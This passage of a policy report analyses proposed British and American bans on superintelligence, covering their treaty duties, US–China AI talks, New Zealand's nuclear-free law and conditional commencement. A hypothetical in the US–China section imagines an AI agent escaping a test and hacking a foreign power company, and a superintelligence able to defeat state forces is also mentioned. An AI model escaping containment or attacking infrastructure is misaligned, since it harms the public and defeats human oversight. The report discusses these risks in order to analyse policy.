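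The delay could be much longer, because Chinese developers learn from American models and use American chips. If losing both halved their pace, they would need 62 months, a delay of more than three years. The delay could also be shorter if they stole the latest American models or hired researchers put out of work by the ban. Castro's fear is still reasonable, since the United States would lose its lead in either case. His statement does not mention the export controls and foreign agreements that the sponsors propose in the bill to address that problem.

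**China.** A Chinese ban would not directly delay superintelligence if American companies were going to build it first, but it could have a large indirect effect. Amodei's first reason for opposing a pause is that authoritarian states must not build superintelligence before democracies do, and Trump makes a similar argument about China. Both would need other reasons if China credibly stopped. But Western governments would be slow to believe that it had, given the Soviet record on biological weapons and how hard it would be for outsiders to inspect Chinese laboratories.

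A British ban would also do almost nothing directly to reduce the danger from advanced AI, especially if companies moved the forbidden work abroad. Foreign systems would still pose a threat, and Britain would lose some jobs, tax revenue and investment. The case for the bill therefore depends on whether other countries would follow. Sobel concedes in his article that the bill "may not, on its own, deliver an international agreement", but he expects it to make the government confront the threat.

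Several peers in the January debate doubted that an agreement was possible soon. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative and former chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee, called a moratorium highly desirable but thought the United States would probably obstruct one while Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer and independent peer, had spoken to colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI research centre, and concluded that a moratorium would be unenforceable. The research on verification gives some reason to think one could be enforced, although many of the tools are not ready.

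### The bills' international duties

Under clause 32, in Part 5 of ControlAI's draft, the Home Secretary "must seek to secure" an agreement whose main purpose is a worldwide ban on superintelligence and restrictions on its precursors. The agreement should include inspections, let other countries join later and include measures to persuade them to do so. Giving this job to the Home Secretary is odd, because the Foreign Secretary runs the embassies that would do most of the work.

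Clause 33 requires her to convene or co-convene at least one international meeting of ministers in each half of the year. She must also work with the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In 2027 Burnham could meet part of this duty through the G20, provided the ministers discussed controlling superintelligence and not just regulating AI in general. The clause does not require China or the United States to attend, so a meeting with two sympathetic governments would apparently be enough.

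Clause 34 deals with the possibility that diplomacy fails. Within six months of royal assent, the Home Secretary must have plans for three situations: a precursor skill approaches a dangerous level, someone anywhere in the world seems likely to build a superintelligence, or someone has built one. The plans must cover the armed forces, intelligence services and police, and set out how to keep the government and essential services running and how officials would inform the public. This may be the most useful part of the bill for dealing with foreign developers, whom Britain could not arrest. But under the draft's definition, a finished superintelligence could defeat the forces the plans rely on, so the plans for the first two situations matter more.

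The government must test the plans in an exercise every six months, counting from when it first publishes them. But the draft requires only that Parliament receive a summary, so a minister could argue that the plans were never published and that no exercise was required. The government must also report to Parliament on international risks and negotiations for each 12-month period, but the draft sets no deadline for delivering the report after the period ends. The first report must also set out Britain's negotiating aims and assess where it could pursue a treaty.

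A campaign group could ask a judge to order a minister to prepare the plans, hold the meetings or deliver the report, because it is easy to tell whether she has done these things. The duty to seek a treaty is much harder to enforce. Judges might treat it like a law from 2000 that required the government to aim to end fuel poverty, as far as reasonably practicable, by certain dates. Friends of the Earth and Help the Aged sued because ministers were going to miss the targets, but the Court of Appeal decided in 2009 that the law required an effort and did not guarantee the result. A Home Secretary who never raised the treaty with another government would probably lose in court, but one who raised it half-heartedly would probably win, since judges avoid telling ministers how to negotiate.

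The US bill is vaguer. Sanders and Casar say in their summary that American policy would be to pursue "international agreements, allied coordination, and policies such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence anywhere. A court could do very little to enforce that. The president decides whether to negotiate, and a treaty would normally need the approval of two-thirds of the senators present.

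A law on sea turtles shows which kinds of duty American courts will enforce. In 1989 Congress told the State Department to start negotiating with other countries to protect turtles from shrimp nets, and banned shrimp imports from countries without adequate protection. In 1993 a federal appeals court refused to enforce the order to negotiate because the Constitution leaves negotiation to the president. Two years later, a trade court ordered the government to apply the import ban worldwide.

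Sanders and Casar should therefore write the export controls into the bill instead of leaving them as a policy. Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would already restrict exports of advanced chips to countries without laws to protect people from AI. That condition is so broad that China could claim its existing AI rules qualify. In a ban on superintelligence, Congress could instead require the buyer's country to have a similar ban and accept inspections.

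### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have begun to talk about AI, but not about a ban. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September. They agreed to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next exchange by November and set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

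The White House called this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government called it an AI dialogue. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the American name does not mean that the two countries have agreed to discuss systems that could overpower a government.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A channel for such alerts could be valuable even without a treaty. If an AI agent escaped from an American test and broke into a Chinese power company, for example, American officials could explain what had happened before China treated the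 break-in as an attack.

Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, they agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that, according to China's state news agency, Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control". This goes further than November 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden agreed only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

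The military promise is still far from a limit on development. Neither side announced any means of checking it, and a country could keep it while its companies tried to build superintelligence. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump told other Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology (The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026)). Chip controls also remain in dispute. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

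The talks weaken the claim that China would refuse any restraint, but they do not show that it would accept a ban. Xi has promoted open-source AI and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices". He might see an American proposal for a ban as an attempt to keep China in second place. The American government could answer that objection better if it had already stopped its own companies from developing advanced AI.

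### New Zealand's nuclear-free law

New Zealand's Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act of 1987 was a test of what a small country can achieve alone. The Act forbids anyone living in New Zealand to make, acquire, possess or control a nuclear weapon there, and the maximum sentence is ten years in prison. The prime minister can admit a foreign warship only if satisfied that it carries no nuclear weapons, and nuclear-powered ships cannot enter.

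The dispute with the United States began before the Act. In February 1985, David Lange's Labour government turned away an American destroyer, the USS *Buchanan*, because the US Navy would not confirm or deny that its ships carried nuclear weapons. The Americans cancelled military exercises with New Zealand and cut back the intelligence they shared. In August 1986 they suspended their promise to defend it under the ANZUS treaty, the security pact between Australia, New Zealand and the United States. They did not impose trade sanctions.

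Some of these consequences lasted for decades, though they became less severe. Senior officials from the two countries resumed normal contact in 1994. The United States let New Zealand's warships back into its military ports in 2012, and in November 2016 an American warship visited New Zealand for the first time in 33 years. New Zealand kept its law throughout. Governments of both main parties had judged the law worth keeping despite the consequences, and it had become part of how many New Zealanders saw their country.

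Few other countries followed New Zealand. South Pacific countries signed a nuclear-free zone treaty in 1985, but it lets each member decide whether to admit nuclear-armed ships. In 1988 the Danish parliament voted to make the government remind visiting warships that Denmark did not allow nuclear weapons in its ports. The prime minister called an election over the vote, and the next government settled on a softer reminder. New Zealand later helped to negotiate the 2017 UN treaty that bans nuclear weapons. More than 70 countries have joined it, but none of them has nuclear weapons.

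If Britain alone banned superintelligence, it could expect a similar result. The law might survive and become popular, and countries without frontier laboratories might copy it, but countries that have them might ignore it. Britain would also get less direct protection than New Zealand did. Keeping nuclear-armed ships out of Auckland gave an enemy less reason to attack the city, but a British ban would not reduce the risk to London from a foreign superintelligence.

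The American response could also affect Britain more. AISI needs American companies to share their models, and British data centres need American chips. In December 2025, the Trump administration paused a technology agreement with Britain over trade disagreements. It might respond similarly to a ban that hurt American companies, although Britain could reduce the risk by agreeing the details with Washington first.

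### Waiting for other countries

A legislature that fears acting alone can make its ban depend on what other countries do.

| | What happens at first | If nobody else acts | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate force | The ban applies to everyone in the country | The ban continues | The country bears the cost alone |
| Commencement when named states act | The law is on the books, but development remains legal | The ban never starts | Any named state can block it |
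| Immediate force with a review date | The ban applies to everyone in the country | Legislators decide whether to keep it | Opponents can campaign for repeal at every review |

ControlAI's draft takes effect three months after royal assent, whatever other governments do. This suits supporters who want Britain to set an example, and it lets inspectors start work early. But it leaves ministers with little to offer in negotiations, because they cannot promise to start a ban that is already in force.

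A conditional ban would suit companies that say they would stop if everyone else did. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined, according to two peers in the Lords debate. Parliament could pass a ban that takes effect when the United States and China have equivalent laws. It would have to decide who judges whether a foreign law is equivalent and what happens if a country passes one but does not enforce it.

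The treaty banning all nuclear test explosions shows the danger of making a treaty's entry into force depend on too many states. It opened for signature in 1996 and can take effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Thirty years later it is still not in force, because nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. Even without the treaty in force, the organisation preparing for it built a worldwide network of monitoring stations, which detected all six of North Korea's tests. No other country is known to have carried out a nuclear test explosion from 1999 to 2025.

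Two conditional bans could also block each other. If the American and Chinese bans each started only once the other was in force, neither would ever start. Drafters could avoid this by making each ban start once the other country had passed a matching law, even if that law had not yet taken effect. Both bans could then begin on the same day, after inspectors had visited the main data centres in each country.

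A ban with a review date avoids the deadlock, but legislators need to set the date according to the country's lead. If Chinese developers are about seven months behind, a review after three years would be far too late for an American senator who worries about losing that lead. Congress could require intelligence agencies to report every three months on what foreign laboratories were doing, and guarantee a vote on the ban if those laboratories appeared to be catching up. Britain has no comparable lead, so Parliament could wait two or three years and then ask whether any other country had joined.

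A legislature could start the supporting measures at once, whichever approach it chooses for the ban. Developers could notify the government of large training runs, chip suppliers could keep registers, and inspectors could visit laboratories, even if the ban would not take effect until other countries acted. These measures would take companies some time and money but would not stop their work, so the country would lose little of its competitive position if no other country followed.
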